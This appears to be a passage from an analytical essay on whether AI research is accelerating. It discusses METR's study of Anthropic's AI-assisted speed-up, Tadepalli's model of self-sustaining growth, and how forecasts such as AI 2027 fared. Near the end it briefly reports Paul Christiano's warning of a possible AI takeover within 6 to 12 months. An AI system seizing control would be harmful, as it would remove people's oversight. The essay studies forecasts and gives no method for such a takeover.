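Naam thinks AI progress is slower than the benchmarks imply, but others think it has been accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models had no external tools. However, that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which was too little to detect a speed-up reliably.

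The most detailed evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks inside the company with access to scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, which fits Kaplan's account of algorithms as the main source of recent progress.

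METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If so, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. The public can do little to check this estimate. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential data that could help other developers. The figure of 1.9 is more reliable because it comes from test scores rather than a judgment about causes.

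Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. To account for these doubts, METR widened its range for the speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Lewis's objection also applies, because calling growth "twice as fast" assumes that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at every level.

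Including the unreleased models changes the shape of the curve. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times without them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. A single jump would bring all later dates forward by the same amount, whereas a higher rate would bring them forward by a growing amount. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the single jump, but they cover only a few months, and under Lindy's law a speed-up that has lasted a year has only an even chance of lasting another.

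### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up AI research, the growth rate might rise with the level of ability, which would make growth hyperbolic. But each advance uses up some of the easiest ideas, so the next one takes more research. Whether the growth rate keeps rising depends on which effect is stronger. One doubling of the rate is not enough to tell, because the rate could stay constant afterward.

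*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out what self-sustaining acceleration would require if a company's computers and human researchers stayed fixed in number. AI would have to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans would limit progress. At the same time, it would have to get more research out of each unit of compute, because the company would otherwise be spreading the same computers over more and more tasks.

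For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli defines a return r, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. Acceleration lasts only if both returns exceed 1. In the long run, the growth rate of AI technology changes in proportion to

(cumulative research)^(r − 1),

where r is the smaller return. If r is 1.07, ten times as much research raises the growth rate by about 17%. If r is 0.45, the growth rate falls by about 72%.

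Those are Tadepalli's central estimate and lower bound for efficiency, and the upper bound is 2.52. The estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Growth became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. It never did so in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Both the central estimate and the 49% are close to the dividing line, so better data on efficiency could change the answer in either direction.

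Naam's figures suggest that agents do less of the research at AI companies than their benchmark horizons imply, which would make the feedback weaker today. These figures have less effect on Tadepalli's calculation, which depends on how fast horizons grow and uses a doubling time of four to seven months. OpenAI's internal data imply a doubling time of five months, which is within that range. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for training and experiments. A compute shortage could stop the acceleration even if both returns exceeded 1.

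METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and was not confident. Some forecasters still brought their dates forward sharply. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*. A forecast that near depends on the rate of progress continuing to rise, not just staying high. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before. If the rate stays there, the next year will bring as much progress as two years at the old rate. If the rate doubles over the year, it will bring as much as 2.9 years did. Since METR's interval for the present rate already runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, a year of data might not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

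### How recent forecasts did

Mowshowitz reports that before METR's study, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. Both underestimated AI, as did the METR researcher who expected agents to take longer to manage 24-hour tasks than they did.

*AI 2027* looks too cautious or too bold depending on the measure. Mowshowitz says that research doubled in speed several months earlier than the scenario predicted. But by Naam's comparison, it greatly overestimated the length of the real tasks that agents at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time. Anyone scoring such a forecast therefore has to specify which of its predictions they are scoring.

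The forecasts that proved too low also covered much the same period, so several forecasters missing the same acceleration is little more evidence than one missing it. Scoring American electricity forecasts in early 1973 would have favored the planners who extended the 7% trend, which ended shortly afterward.
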